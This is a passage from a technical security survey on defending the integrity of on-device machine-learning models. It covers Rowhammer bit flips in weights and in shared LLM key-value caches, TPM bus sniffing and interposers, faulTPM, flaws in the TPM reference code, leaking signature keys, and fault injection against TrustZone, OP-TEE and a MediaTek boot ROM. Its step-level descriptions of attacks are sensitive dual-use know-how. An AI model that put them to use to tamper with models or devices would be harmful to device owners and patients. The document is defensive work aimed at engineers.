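RADAR and HASHTAG both assume that their signatures and secrets sit in on-chip memory that the attacker can't alter. TrustZone can provide this, since the signatures and secrets take up only a few kilobytes and fit easily into the secure on-chip memory of a phone-class processor. If the comparison also runs there, neither malware in the normal world nor a bit flip in DRAM can make it skip a mismatch.

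The comparison code needs this protection more than the reference digest does. A random flip in a stored SHA-256 digest causes a false alarm because the correct model no longer matches, but a flip in the comparison code can prevent any alarm. BitShield leaves the final range check to the user's own software, so that check would be a good candidate to run in the secure world.

TrustZone does not guarantee that secure memory in DRAM is safe from Rowhammer. It blocks access to forbidden addresses, but a Rowhammer attacker uses only permitted ones, and the disturbance spreads through the chip itself. If the secure region shares a DRAM chip with ordinary memory, a secure row could lie next to one that an ordinary program can read. This matters for TZ-LLM, which protects a language model by extending the secure region over main memory, and for NeuroPots, a defence that, according to Yan and colleagues,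 restores damaged weights from a clean copy in a TEE. None of these Rowhammer studies attacked secure-world memory, so this risk is inferred from how DRAM works.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that their secrets would be safe even in DRAM, because they take up less than 5 KB and so are too small a target. CoarseHammer weakens that argument, because researchers had also said that biases were too small a target. Leaving unused rows between the secure and normal worlds' memory would be a better protection, as would error-correcting code (ECC) memory, although attackers have defeated some forms of ECC by flipping several bits at once.

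A system attacker gains little from using Rowhammer on weights in the normal world, because they can overwrite those weights directly. They can also skip the secure world's check, so the check needs the same safeguard as a start-up check, such as a signing key that the secure world uses only if the weights have recently passed.

### State that a digest of the weights leaves out

Even a perfect check of the weights doesn't cover the model's inputs, its activations (the intermediate results of each layer) or any state it saves for later. Activations are a poor target for Rowhammer because the next inference overwrites them, but saved state lasts longer.

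Language models save intermediate results for text they have already processed in a key-value cache. A server can share part of this cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a hospital's standing instructions for writing summaries. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, April 2026) examines what happens if a bit in the shared part flips in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Yamamoto and Matsuura changed the bits in software, and they say nobody has yet shown a Rowhammer attack reaching a chosen block in the shared part.

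Researchers flipped each of the 16 bit positions in turn, in 2,400 trials on a model with 8 billion parameters. For 13 positions, the output nearly always stayed fluent, though it often changed. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". A similar swap of drug names in a patient's summary would be hard to spot. Depending on the position, a flip changed the answers to between 20% and 92% of the requests that shared the damaged text, while requests with a different opening were unaffected. The damage didn't fade over the next 100 requests.

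Developers cannot supply a reference digest for this cache because the server creates its contents while running, so Yamamoto and Matsuura have the server hash each block when it is complete and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 flips in their test, with no false alarms and no measurable loss of speed. However, the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processors share memory. On a server with a separate graphics card, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block across a slower link.

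The second hash shows only that a block hasn't changed since the first hash. If a damaged weight produced the block, its digest will match every time, so the server has to check the weights as well. A bit can also flip after the second hash but before the graphics processor reads the block. The maintainers of vLLM declined the proposed patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

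## Attacks on the trusted platform module

The Moxa UC-1222A, a small Arm computer for industrial sites, encrypts its storage and keeps the key in a separate TPM chip. In 2026 the security company Cyloq found that the TPM sends this key to the main processor unencrypted whenever the computer starts. The TPM sends the key in its reply to an NV read, the command that fetches a value from an NV index. According to Moxa's security advisory *CVE-2026-0714, CVE-2026-0715*, an attacker has to open the device and attach equipment to the wires between the two chips. They can then record the key and decrypt the storage elsewhere.

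The TPM worked as its designers intended. It released the key to software that was authorized under its access rules, but those rules do not protect the key on the wires outside the chip.

An attacker can get a device to accept a changed model by using a stolen key, altering a digest on its way to or from the TPM, or forging the signed report that a remote server relies on.

### Reading a key

Encryption stops a thief from reading a model on the Moxa's disk and makes it hard to replace the model with another that works. An attacker who has the key can read the model, replace it, change any reference digest stored beside it, and write everything back under the same encryption. The key doesn't change between boots, so the attacker needs to record it only once.

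The ward computer from the earlier example has the same weakness if its TPM is a separate chip. The chip releases two sealed keys at start-up, one for decrypting the model and one for authenticating messages to the nurses' station. An attacker who records what the TPM sends during a normal start-up gets both keys without changing any measurement. They can then send "rhythm normal" from any computer, and the nurses' station will accept it.

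Secura's *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* describes these attacks as inherent to separate TPM chips, which need some connection to the main processor. One defence is a PIN that the user must enter before the TPM releases the key. This stops a thief who doesn't know the PIN from starting the device and recording the key, but nobody is there to enter it when a pump sensor restarts at night. Physical attacks are also more likely on embedded devices because, as sigma star's *TPM on embedded systems* (2026) points out, they often run unattended in hostile places, whereas an owner can lock a laptop away.

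Recording a reference digest from the wires does no harm, because the digest is public. Altering it on the way is another matter.

### Altering a digest on the wires

Suppose the ward computer keeps the reference digest d in an NV index. The attacker replaces the model with one whose digest is d\* and connects a small device that changes the TPM's reply from d to d\*. The checking program hashes the model, gets d\*, and finds a match. Neither locking the index nor checking its Name helps, because the value inside the TPM never changed.

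A developer's signature on the digest would help here, because the attacker can't supply a valid one for d\* if the program verifies it with a public key in its own measured code. The attacker could still supply an older digest with a valid signature. If the program reads a version counter from the TPM to detect this, the attacker can alter that reply as well. A sealing policy that includes the counter is safer because the TPM checks the counter internally.

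*TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes an interposer, a cheap microcontroller that sits between the TPM and the main processor and can alter the messages it passes between them. On computers where the TPM plugs into a socket, a practised attacker could insert one in seconds. Boone concentrated on PCR measurements rather than model digests, but an interposer can change either kind of message.

When the ward computer's kernel measures a tampered model, it sends m\* to the TPM. An interposer can replace m\* with the approved digest m. The PCR then holds P₃, and the TPM releases any key sealed to that value. To deceive a remote server, the attacker must also change the entry in the kernel's log from m\* to m. Otherwise the server calculates H(P₂ ‖ m\*), which doesn't match the signed P₃. Changing the log is easy if the attacker also controls the computer's software or its network connection.

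*TPM Security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes another way to reach P₃. The attacker resets the TPM while the main processor keeps running, which returns the PCRs to zero, and then sends the digests b, k and m in the right order. All three are public, so the attacker doesn't need to intercept anything.

An interposer can also attack the software that reads the TPM's replies. Boone found more than 30 memory-corruption bugs in such software, including six in the Linux kernel and ten in EDK II, a widely used base for PC firmware. In one program, a reply to an NV read could overflow its buffer. An attacker who exploited a bug like this could take over a computer that had started with approved software, and the PCRs would still look normal. Linux 4.16 included fixes, but a device with old firmware may still have the bugs.

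Developers have disagreed about whether the TPM should protect against tampering on its link to the processor. In a 2018 discussion among Linux developers, *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, one participant argued that the use of PCRs had always assumed a secure link, so someone who can alter measurements has already compromised the circuit board, and encryption is the wrong remedy. Another replied that the TPM's cryptography is supposed to stop this kind of interference. Assuming a secure link is reasonable for a server in a locked room but much less reasonable for a sensor on a factory wall.

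### Protected sessions

TPM 2.0 has a defence against both reading and altering, called a session. The main processor and the TPM agree on a temporary key and use it to authenticate their messages. They can also use it to encrypt sensitive values. Leaving out some details, the session key is

K = KDF(a ‖ s, n₁, n₂),

where KDF is a function for deriving keys, a is a password, s is a random salt, and n₁ and n₂ are random numbers from the two sides. The processor encrypts the salt with one of the TPM's public keys, so an eavesdropper can't read it. Each message then carries an authentication code,

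tag = HMAC(K ‖ a, H(message) ‖ n₁ ‖ n₂),

where HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. An interposer that changes d to d\* can't produce the matching tag. Both sides choose new random numbers as the session continues, so a recorded reply won't work later.

Authentication is enough for a reference digest. A disk key also needs encryption, which is a separate option within the session.

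Sessions are easy to set up insecurely. If the password is empty and the software leaves out the salt, K depends only on n₁ and n₂. Both numbers cross the wires unencrypted, so anyone who records them can calculate K.

Moxa's first repair may have failed because of a mistake like this. Moxa's *CVE-2026-9266*, an advisory from June 2026, reports that the company had added encryption to the TPM's messages, but that a missing session setting made the encryption ineffective. An attacker could still record the traffic and work out the disk key. Moxa doesn't say which setting was missing, though leaving out the salt would have this effect. The advisory covers nine series of industrial computers and controllers. Moxa has released new updates for eight of them and advises controlling physical access to the affected models in the ninth, the V2406C.

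Even a salted session can fail if the software doesn't verify the TPM's public key. An interposer can substitute its own public key for the TPM's, decrypt the salt, and set up separate sessions with the software and the TPM. To prevent this, the software has to check the key against a certificate from the manufacturer or a copy saved earlier. Boone found that developers generally skipped sessions wherever the standard made them optional, and that one program authenticated its commands but never checked the authentication codes on the replies.

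### What Linux protects

Linux 6.10, released in 2024, added sessions to the kernel's own TPM commands. Phoronix's *Linux 6.10 Adding TPM Bus Encryption & Integrity Protection* reported that recent attacks with interposers had prompted the change. The kernel authenticates its PCR measurements and encrypts sealed keys and random numbers. It doesn't add sessions to commands from other programs, so if the ward computer's checking program reads a digest from an NV index, that program has to set up its own session.

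The kernel creates the salt using the null key, a TPM key that changes whenever the TPM resets. If an attacker resets the TPM and replays the approved digests, the kernel's later commands fail because the key has changed. The failure reveals the attack, but perhaps only after the TPM has released a secret.

The kernel can't verify at first that the null key came from the TPM and not from an interposer. It therefore records the key's name, and a later program is supposed to have the TPM certify the key. In an August 2025 message archived by Patchew, Google engineer Chris Fenner objected that this reasoning is circular, because the kernel measured the checking program through the same unchecked session. If an interposer hid a change to that program, the program's result can't be trusted. A remote server can't verify the key's origin either, because it has no certain way to identify which key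 the kernel used.

Fenner also timed PCR extension on a computer with an Infineon SLB9670 TPM. It took 4 to 5 milliseconds without a session and 139 milliseconds with one, of which 108 were spent starting the session and extending the register. The extra 0.13 seconds hardly matters for a device that measures one model, but if IMA measures 1,000 files during start-up, the added delay is more than two minutes.

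He proposed turning the feature off by default and said that Google had already done so in its own kernels. Jarkko Sakkinen, who maintains the kernel's TPM code, accepted that the feature in its current form was at most an extra layer of defence. He suggested replacing the null key with a permanent one that the owner can certify beforehand, and argued that home servers and similar appliances need this protection because they aren't guarded like data centres.

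The kernel had turned the feature on by default only for 64-bit PC processors, so the dispute over the default did not concern Arm devices. A manufacturer that wants the feature on an Arm device has to enable it and test that the device's TPM supports it, because once it is on, a TPM without the necessary functions stops working under Linux.

Sakkinen's suggestion suits a manufacturer that builds both the board and the start-up software. The manufacturer could store the TPM's permanent public key in the software at the factory, so an interposer couldn't substitute its own. This still wouldn't stop an attacker who resets the TPM and opens a session of their own, because the TPM accepts measurements from anyone. To keep a sealed key from that attacker, the key's policy must also require a secret that only the main processor holds, which could be kept in TrustZone.

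### faulTPM: the whole state at once

With a firmware TPM, an attacker who holds the device has to attack the processor instead of the wires. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues attacked AMD's firmware TPM, which runs on a small secure processor inside the main chip. They briefly lowered the secure processor's supply voltage during start-up so that it accepted their code instead of AMD's. Their code extracted a secret unique to that chip. They used the secret to derive the keys that protect the firmware TPM's saved data, then decrypted the data.

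The attack takes two to three hours with the device and about $200 of equipment. It reveals more than recording the wires does, because the attacker gets everything the firmware TPM stores and not just the data being sent. PCR policies don't protect a sealed key, because the attacker decrypts it directly without needing the TPM to release it. The attacker can also avoid the limit on PIN guesses by testing them on another computer. Jacob and colleagues concluded that, under this attack, disk encryption with a TPM and a PIN is weaker than encryption with a good passphrase and no TPM.

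They demonstrated the attack on disk encryption, not on a model check, but the consequences for a model are similar. The attacker could decrypt a sealed model and sign false reports with keys derived from the stolen data. Because the derived keys protect that data, the attacker could probably also write altered data back, including a different reference digest in a locked NV index.

Jacob and colleagues tested AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors but not Zen 4 or later, so their results don't show whether newer chips are vulnerable. Besides voltage faults, the secure processor has had a flaw that could let attackers interfere with its handling of cryptographic keys, according to heise online's *AMD plugs security leaks in crypto coprocessor and TPM*. Researchers reported the flaw in 2023, and AMD spent two years on the fixes.

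### Forged reports from flaws in the reference code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes sample code for TPM 2.0 that manufacturers use to build products, so one mistake in the code can affect many products. In 2025, for example, AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* confirmed that a flaw in the sample code could expose data from AMD's firmware TPM. In August 2026, the group disclosed two more flaws, found by researchers at Intel, that let an attacker forge reports without opening the device.

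Both flaws defeat the step in which a server decides whether to trust a new attestation key. The server encrypts a secret that a TPM can decrypt only if it holds both the right endorsement key and the new key. If the device returns the secret, the server issues a certificate for the new key.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes CVE-2026-6726, a flaw that can make the TPM attest to a key it doesn't hold. The sample code stores loaded keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same memory slots and doesn't clear a slot before reusing it. An attacker can therefore leave the Name of their own public key in a slot and get the TPM to treat it as the Name of a protected key. The private key stays on the attacker's computer, so once the server has certified the public key, the attacker can sign a report containing any PCR values.

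CVE-2026-6727 is a leak in which the time the TPM takes to decrypt data with an RSA key reveals a little about the result. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) explains that an attacker can send many related requests, measure the response times, and recover the server's secret. The attacker can then claim a certificate for their own key. The same leak exposes the salt of any session that used an RSA key, so an attacker can also undo the protection of traffic on the wires.

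Both attacks require administrator-level access to the TPM's commands, but remote attestation exists largely to expose intruders who have such access. Malware on the ward computer could get a certificate for its own key, then report P₃ while a different model runs. A server would be better protected if it accepted one attestation key at the factory and no others afterwards, because both attacks depend on certifying a new key. Neither advisory lists changing a PCR or opening a key sealed inside the TPM as an effect.

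### Fixes and vendor status

The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 vendors and organisations. As of 12 August 2026, AMD and Intel were affected by both flaws, four others were not, and the status of the remaining 31 was unknown. Those 31 included Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, which make separate TPM chips, as well as Arm, Qualcomm and NXP. The buyer of an Arm device therefore has to ask its manufacturer whether the device is affected.

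AMD released most of its fixes to computer makers between May and August, and those for most of its embedded processors date from July. Owners must wait for their computer's maker to issue an update. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists the fixes by processor. The bulletin's opening paragraph describes the 2025 flaw, apparently by mistake, so its table of vulnerabilities is more reliable.

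A server's operator can act before every device is repaired. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) describes a different way to certify attestation keys that lets the server tell whether a key is inside the TPM, even if the TPM is unrepaired. The simplest remedy for the timing leak is to stop accepting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones, which PC TPMs have had to support since 2015.

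If RSA is unavoidable, the server can set a deadline for the device's response. The attack needs about one decryption per bit, or about 2,048 for a 2,048-bit RSA key. At 100 milliseconds per decryption, that takes about 205 seconds, while an honest device needs a tenth of a second. With a deadline of 100 seconds, the attacker would recover less than half of the bits. Sending two secrets at once doubles the attacker's work, because a TPM usually handles one command at a time. The deadline only works if the operator knows the speed of the fastest vulnerable TPM in use.

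Updating the TPM doesn't cancel a certificate that an attacker has already obtained, so the operator should revoke the old attestation keys after the update and issue new certificates. Some TPMs may also allow a rollback to older firmware, even though the TPM is supposed to detect rollback. The guidance recommends checking the TPM as often as practical instead of trusting it indefinitely after one update.

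### Signatures that reveal the key

An attacker can also forge reports by recovering the real attestation key from its signatures. In Schnorr's protocol, described earlier, the signer's answer is s = k + cx, so anyone who learns the random number k can calculate the private key

x = (s − k) / c.

The attacker may not need all of k. If the TPM generates random numbers with some predictable bits, the attacker may be able to recover the signing key from several signatures. ECDSA, a more common elliptic-curve signature scheme, has the same weakness.

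In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes by collecting keys, signatures and timings from 78 TPM versions by six manufacturers, including separate chips and firmware TPMs. Products from three manufacturers leaked information about k. The worst leak was in certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM, where an attacker could calculate the private key from nine signatures without measuring timings. They also found leaks in several Nuvoton chips that an attacker could exploit only by measuring how long each signature takes.

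The Intel leak particularly affects attestation because every report contains a signature. If a device signed one report a day with an affected scheme, anyone who kept nine days of reports could calculate its key without touching the device. A firmware update stops new leaks, but an attacker can still calculate the old key from the old signatures, so the owner also has to replace the key.

Many TPMs hold security certificates from independent laboratories, but certification didn't prevent the leaks. Svenda and colleagues also found that some known flaws had no public vulnerability number and that it was unclear whether manufacturers had fixed them. A device maker therefore can't rely on searching vulnerability lists to show that a TPM is secure.

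### Why a leaked key spares a local check

A remote server receives only the signed report, so an attacker who has copied the attestation key can sign the reference digest with each fresh challenge and send the report from any computer. The server can't distinguish this from a genuine report, and nothing on the device shows that the key has leaked.

A leaked attestation key doesn't help an attacker defeat a local comparison of digests, because the comparison doesn't use that key. IMA's signature check is also unaffected, because it relies on the developer's key.

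This is true only if the leak is limited to the key. An attacker who extracted the key with faulTPM may also be able to change a reference digest stored in the same firmware TPM. If the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker with access to the wires connecting it can change the reference digest without learning any key, and the server would still receive genuinely signed reports. A local check and a remote check therefore complement each other best when the reference digest, or the public key that verifies it, is stored outside the TPM.

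### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

Moving a TPM from the circuit board into the processor removes the exposed wires but exposes the TPM to attacks on the processor.

| Attack | Separate TPM chip | Firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or altering messages on the board | Possible, unless the software sets up sessions correctly | No exposed wires between processor and TPM |
| Taking over the processor's TEE | Doesn't expose the TPM's stored keys or erase past measurements | Exposes the keys and the measurements |
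| Physical attack on the chip that holds the keys | Usually difficult, because makers harden these chips | Depends on the processor; hours and about $200 for the AMD chips tested |
| Flaws in the shared sample code | Status of most makers unknown in August 2026 | AMD and Intel affected |

Attacking the inside of a separate chip is harder than attacking the wires outside it. Boone gives the example of Christopher Tarnovsky, who extracted secrets from an Infineon chip in 2010 but had to remove its packaging with acid and work on the circuit with a focused ion beam. Few attackers would do this if they could record the same key from the wires.

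Whether a separate TPM chip or a firmware TPM is better therefore depends on who can reach the device. The ward computer is in a room with staff around it, so malware is probably a greater danger than someone opening the case, and a separate chip protects its keys even if the rest of the computer is compromised. A thief could take the pump sensor away and work on it for days. A separate chip without protected sessions would be a poor choice for the sensor, and a firmware TPM would be better only if the processor resists voltage faults.

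Microsoft's Pluton, a security processor built into some manufacturers' main chips, combines features of both. It has no exposed wires and is separate from the TEE that runs other secure software, but mistakes in the TPM's own code can still affect it. AMD's list of fixes for the 2026 flaws includes versions for Pluton, which for some processors came two months or more after the fix for the ordinary firmware TPM.

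On Arm devices, a firmware TPM can run in TrustZone on OP-TEE, as sigma star notes. A manufacturer that uses one to avoid the Moxa's problem depends only on TrustZone's secure world.

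## Attacks on TrustZone

TrustZone controls which software can reach which memory, but it doesn't ensure that the processor executes instructions correctly when someone interferes with the chip. Trusted Firmware's *Introduction to Physical protection for MCU developers* lists fault injection among the attacks that TrustZone cannot address. For example, a short electromagnetic pulse or a brief drop in supply voltage can make the processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. If this happens while secure-world code is running, the code does the wrong thing without breaking any access rule.

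An attacker can defeat a model check by changing the reference digest, skipping the comparison, or forging the result that a remote server receives. Fault injection can enable all three, as can some flaws that malware can exploit without physical access to the device.

### Why a single branch is fragile

Suppose the heart monitor's secure world hashes the model and compares all 256 bits with the reference digest. The comparison function returns 0 for a match and a nonzero number for a mismatch. The next instruction jumps to an error routine if the result isn't 0.

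An attacker who can inject faults can get the monitor to load the wrong model by making the processor skip that one jump or by changing the returned number to 0. Neither method requires a second model with the same digest. The reference digest stays the same, and the hash function still works correctly.

*Faults in Our Bus* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) describes an attack on OP-TEE that used a fault of this kind. OP-TEE checks the signature of a trusted application, a program that runs in the secure world, before loading it. The checking function returns 0 if the signature is valid and a large number if it isn't. The attackers aimed electromagnetic pulses at the wires between the processor and the memory chip on Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 boards. The pulses changed the large number to 0, so OP-TEE ran an application that the attackers had signed themselves.

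The attackers timed the pulse by monitoring the board's power use. Checking an RSA signature requires many multiplications, which use more power than most operations, and the function returns its result just afterwards. The attackers didn't have to restart the board or open the processor's casing. They needed two laboratory signal generators, an amplifier, an oscilloscope, a small probe, and the ability to run an ordinary program in the normal world.

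Of 10,000 test pulses aimed at single instructions, 62% corrupted the data, and 27% of those, or about one pulse in six overall, set the whole value to 0. Mishra and colleagues estimate that an attack needs around 40 pulses. At the test rate, that many pulses would almost certainly produce at least one success. The real check is harder to attack than the test program because badly timed pulses made the board restart.

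The malicious application could then pose as the device's model checker. OP-TEE identifies trusted applications by a public number, and Mishra and colleagues found that it allows two applications to have the same number. OP-TEE may then send requests meant for the real checker to the malicious application, which could answer "match" for every model. If the device also uses this number to separate the applications' stored data, the malicious application could probably change the reference digest or use the real checker's signing key.

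The Raspberry Pi 3 is an easy target in some respects because its version of OP-TEE lacks secure boot and secure memory. OP-TEE's developers recommend that version only for education. However, the attack also worked on MyTEE, a variant that adds memory protection, and OP-TEE's developers agreed that the attack could probably work on other devices.

### Preventing TrustZone from switching on

On a microcontroller, start-up code has to switch on TrustZone's memory rules by writing to registers. If a fault makes the processor skip those writes, the rules never take effect. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) made processors skip these writes by briefly interrupting the power supply.

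A single fault is not enough on the attacked NXP chips because a second controller, on the chip's internal bus, repeats the security checks. To protect that controller from faults, the start-up code writes the controller's "on" value to two registers, and the hardware raises an alarm if they differ. The attacker therefore has to skip three writes and then stop the processor from leaving the secure state at the end of start-up.

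| What the attacker achieved in one start-up | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Kept the first set of memory rules off | 45.1% |
| Also kept the second controller off | 2.5% |
| Also skipped the duplicate register | 0.23% |
| Also kept the processor in the secure state | 0.0003% |

The equipment made a million attempts in a day and a half, so even the last success rate works out to about one success every 12 hours. A table in the paper gives a rate ten times lower, which doesn't fit that timing. Finding the right moments to inject the faults took another 3.5 to 14 hours.

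The attackers connected wires to the chip's power supply and built their own low-cost device to control the faults. Laser fault injection, by comparison, typically requires equipment costing about $100,000. The attackers could practise on an identical chip because NXP publishes the start-up code that it encourages customers to use.

After a successful attack, normal-world software can read and write secure memory. It can change a reference digest stored there, patch the code that compares digests, and copy the attestation key. The attacker still needs hostile software on the chip, which secure boot should reject, so they may need a software bug or another fault. Restarting the device restores the isolation, but the attacker keeps any copied key.

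Saß and colleagues also broke TrustZone on STMicroelectronics' STM32L5 chips, the family that VECODI runs on. This attack required only some of the same faults, plus an extra one if the chip was running at a high clock speed.

An attacker can sometimes cause such faults without holding the device. Saß and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, an attack in which software misused a chip's power-management controls to break TrustZone's protection. Mishra and colleagues say operating systems now restrict access to those controls. A system attacker might get around such a restriction, because it is part of the operating system they have taken over.

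### Making the comparison harder to skip

OP-TEE's developers responded to the Raspberry Pi attack by adding redundant checks. OP-TEE now compares important results a second time and stops if the two comparisons give different results. Mishra and colleagues tested this change and found that it blocked their attack.

They also suggest using a number other than 0 to mean success, because their faults often produced 0. Their other faults changed only the upper half of a 32-bit number. If the codes for success and failure also differ in the lower half, neither kind of fault can turn a failure into a success.

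Repeating a check protects less against an attacker who can cause two faults. In a simulation of NXP's duplicate registers, Saß and colleagues skipped both writes in 21% of attempts. The writes always happened at the same moments, so once the attackers found the right timing, they could reuse it.

Random delays make the timing unpredictable. If the processor waits between zero and nine clock cycles before each of two writes, there are 100 possible combinations, and the attacker's chance of hitting both writes falls to about a hundredth of what it was. An attack that succeeds every half day would then take about 50 days.

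The delay should come after the last operation that an attacker can recognise and before the device acts on the result. Mishra and colleagues' attackers could tell from the power use when the signature check was ending, so a delay before the check wouldn't have affected them.

A designer can also avoid the branch by using the digest in a calculation. Suppose K is the key that authenticates the monitor's messages, s is a secret in the secure world, and d is the reference digest. The device stores

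W = K ⊕ KDF(s, d)

and, after hashing the model M′ that it finds, computes

W ⊕ KDF(s, H(M′)).

The result is K only if H(M′) = d. The attacker has no jump to skip, and a random fault is likely to give a useless key. BitShield uses a similar method to protect its own code. An attacker could still try to make the device use d in place of H(M′), since d is public, but that requires a more precise fault. The designer also has to stop the device from keeping a usable copy of K anywhere else.

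### A fault in the first program

None of these measures helps if the attacker takes over the processor before the secure-world software starts. *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (Ledger, 2025) describes how the Donjon, Ledger's security research team, did this to the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a processor used in many Android phones. They attacked the boot ROM, which is built into the chip and is the first program to run.

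If the boot ROM can't find a validly signed program to run next, it accepts diagnostic commands over a cable. These include commands to read and write memory, but only at a few approved addresses. The team used an electromagnetic pulse to get the processor past the address check. They could then overwrite the boot ROM's working memory and run their own code with the highest privileges on the chip.

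Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so a success would take about two to 17 minutes on average. The team had to take the phone apart and used laboratory power supplies with a pulse generator and control board whose designs Ledger has published. Developing the attack took about three months.

On the nurse's phone, this attacker could skip the comparison, change any reference digest that the secure world can write, and sign reports with any key that software on the main processor can use. They couldn't change a hash that the manufacturer had burned into the chip's fuses, but they could run code that doesn't check it. The attack doesn't alter the boot ROM, so an ordinary restart should restore the approved software. The attacker would then have to repeat the attack to regain control, though any key they had already copied would still sign reports.

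A software update can't repair the boot ROM. MediaTek told the Donjon that electromagnetic attacks are out of scope for this chip, which it designed for consumer products, and that makers of more sensitive products should add their own protection. Ledger sells devices that keep cryptocurrency keys in separate security chips, so it has a commercial interest in recommending such chips, but MediaTek didn't dispute the attack in its reply. A company that builds a medical device around a phone processor needs to know whether the chip's maker considers protection against physical attacks its responsibility.

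### The MediaTek flaw CVE-2026-20435

The Donjon also reported a flaw in the preloader, the program that the boot ROM starts. MediaTek could fix this flaw because the preloader is ordinary software. MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026) describes a logic error that can let someone read identifiers unique to the device. It rates the flaw as medium severity and lists 35 affected chips, including the one in the boot ROM attack. *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, gives the flaw a score of 4.6 out of 10. An attacker needs physical access, and the entry records a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity.

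In practice, the flaw exposed more than identifiers. According to Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, the Donjon extracted the PIN and cryptocurrency recovery phrases from a CMF Phone 1 in less than a minute, without starting Android. This was probably possible because the phone derives its storage keys partly from such identifiers, as Microsoft's firmware TPM did.

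Ledger suggested that the problem came from Trustonic's secure-world software. Trustonic replied that the same version of its software doesn't have the problem on other manufacturers' chips, and that some MediaTek chips don't use its software. MediaTek's bulletin places the error in the preloader, which supports Trustonic's reply and means that phones with other secure-world software could also be affected. MediaTek sent the fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026, but it protects a phone only after the owner installs the maker's update.

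The "none" for integrity could mislead someone designing a model check. The flaw doesn't let an attacker skip a comparison directly, but the secure world may protect its stored reference digest with a key derived from the leaked values. If it does, an attacker who works out that key can change the digest and make the altered storage look genuine. If the attestation key is stored the same way, the attacker can also forge reports.

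Android Authority says that Pixel phones, iPhones and many phones with Snapdragon processors keep sensitive data in a dedicated security processor. Storing the attestation key there would protect it better. But the model would still run on the main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor could send the security processor a false digest to sign.

### Secure memory with a second address

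In June 2026, the Austrian company sigma star disclosed a flaw that malware can exploit without physical access to the device. On NXP's i.MX 8M chips, a memory controller is supposed to block the normal world from accessing OP-TEE's memory. sigma star's *TrustZone Intermezzo* (2026) reports that OP-TEE didn't enable this controller by default before version 4.2.0, and that Linux on a test board could read OP-TEE's memory directly.

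Switching the controller on didn't fully solve the problem. The memory hardware ignores the upper part of an address, so two different addresses can refer to the same memory location. The controller checks the whole address, so its rule blocking the usual address of OP-TEE's memory didn't cover the second address, and it applied its default rule there instead.

The default rule is safe when the chip starts. But U-Boot, a widely used bootloader, had changed it to allow access from the normal world because some components, such as USB controllers, didn't work with secure memory. Using the second address, sigma star could again read OP-TEE's memory from Linux.

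An attacker needs to control the Linux kernel to do this, but TrustZone is meant to protect the secure world even from an attacker with that control. According to sigma star, the attacker could read or even alter the secure world's keys. They could presumably also change the reference digest, patch the comparison, and set a firmware TPM's PCRs to any value.

The first attempts to read the memory failed only because Linux blocked them, so a careless test would have missed the flaw. One kernel setting restricted programs' access to memory, and OP-TEE had marked the region as off-limits to Linux. Malware that controls the kernel can ignore both restrictions. To test a board properly, a manufacturer has to remove them first, then try the alternative addresses as well as the usual one.

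The developers disagreed about who should fix the default rule. Li (2026), in *TZASC misconfiguration on i.mx8m*, argued for NXP that OP-TEE should close it, because U-Boot also runs on devices without OP-TEE and undoing U-Boot's change would break other software. sigma star argues that other components shouldn't open the rule in the first place. OP-TEE 4.10.0 and later can check the rule at start-up and stop if it is open, but the manufacturer has to enable this option. These problems had no CVE numbers when sigma star published its report, so a manufacturer searching vulnerability databases could have missed them.

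WithSecure's *OP-TEE TrustZone bypass on multiple NXP i.MX models* describes a similar problem on other NXP chips, i.MX6 and i.MX7 models on which the normal world could read and write secure memory. The OP-TEE project rated that problem "low". According to its documentation, OP-TEE leaves several of NXP's protection modules open by default because no single configuration suits every customer. A chip with TrustZone may therefore lack isolated memory until the device's manufacturer configures it.

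### Bugs in secure-world software

Malware can enter the secure world through a bug in its software, even when the memory settings are right. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33317* (2026) describes a flaw in an OP-TEE application that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. In versions 3.13.0 to 4.10.0, a malformed request could make the application read and write beyond the end of a buffer. The flaw's severity score is 8.7 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33317* (2026), the official record, listed no known attacks as of 24 April.

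A device may keep its attestation key in this application. If an attacker could use the bug to take control of the application, they could sign false reports with the key. A reference digest in a different trusted application would be better protected, because OP-TEE gives each application its own memory.

*CVE-2026-40257* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports a bug in OP-TEE's accelerated SHA-3 hashing code that could overwrite the memory of the secure world's kernel. That memory may hold working data for every secure service, so an attacker who could control the overwrite might be able to change a reference digest or the result of a comparison. A model check that uses SHA-256 doesn't call the faulty code, but another service on the same device might. OP-TEE 4.11.0 fixes this bug and was also due to include the fix for the key-storage application.

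### Old versions with valid signatures

When a trusted application is fixed, the signature on its old version remains valid. In 2017 Gal Beniamini of Google's Project Zero reported that most phones using Qualcomm's or Trustonic's secure-world software would still load old versions with known flaws. An attacker who controlled Android could put the old file back, get the secure world to load it, and exploit the bug that the manufacturer had fixed.

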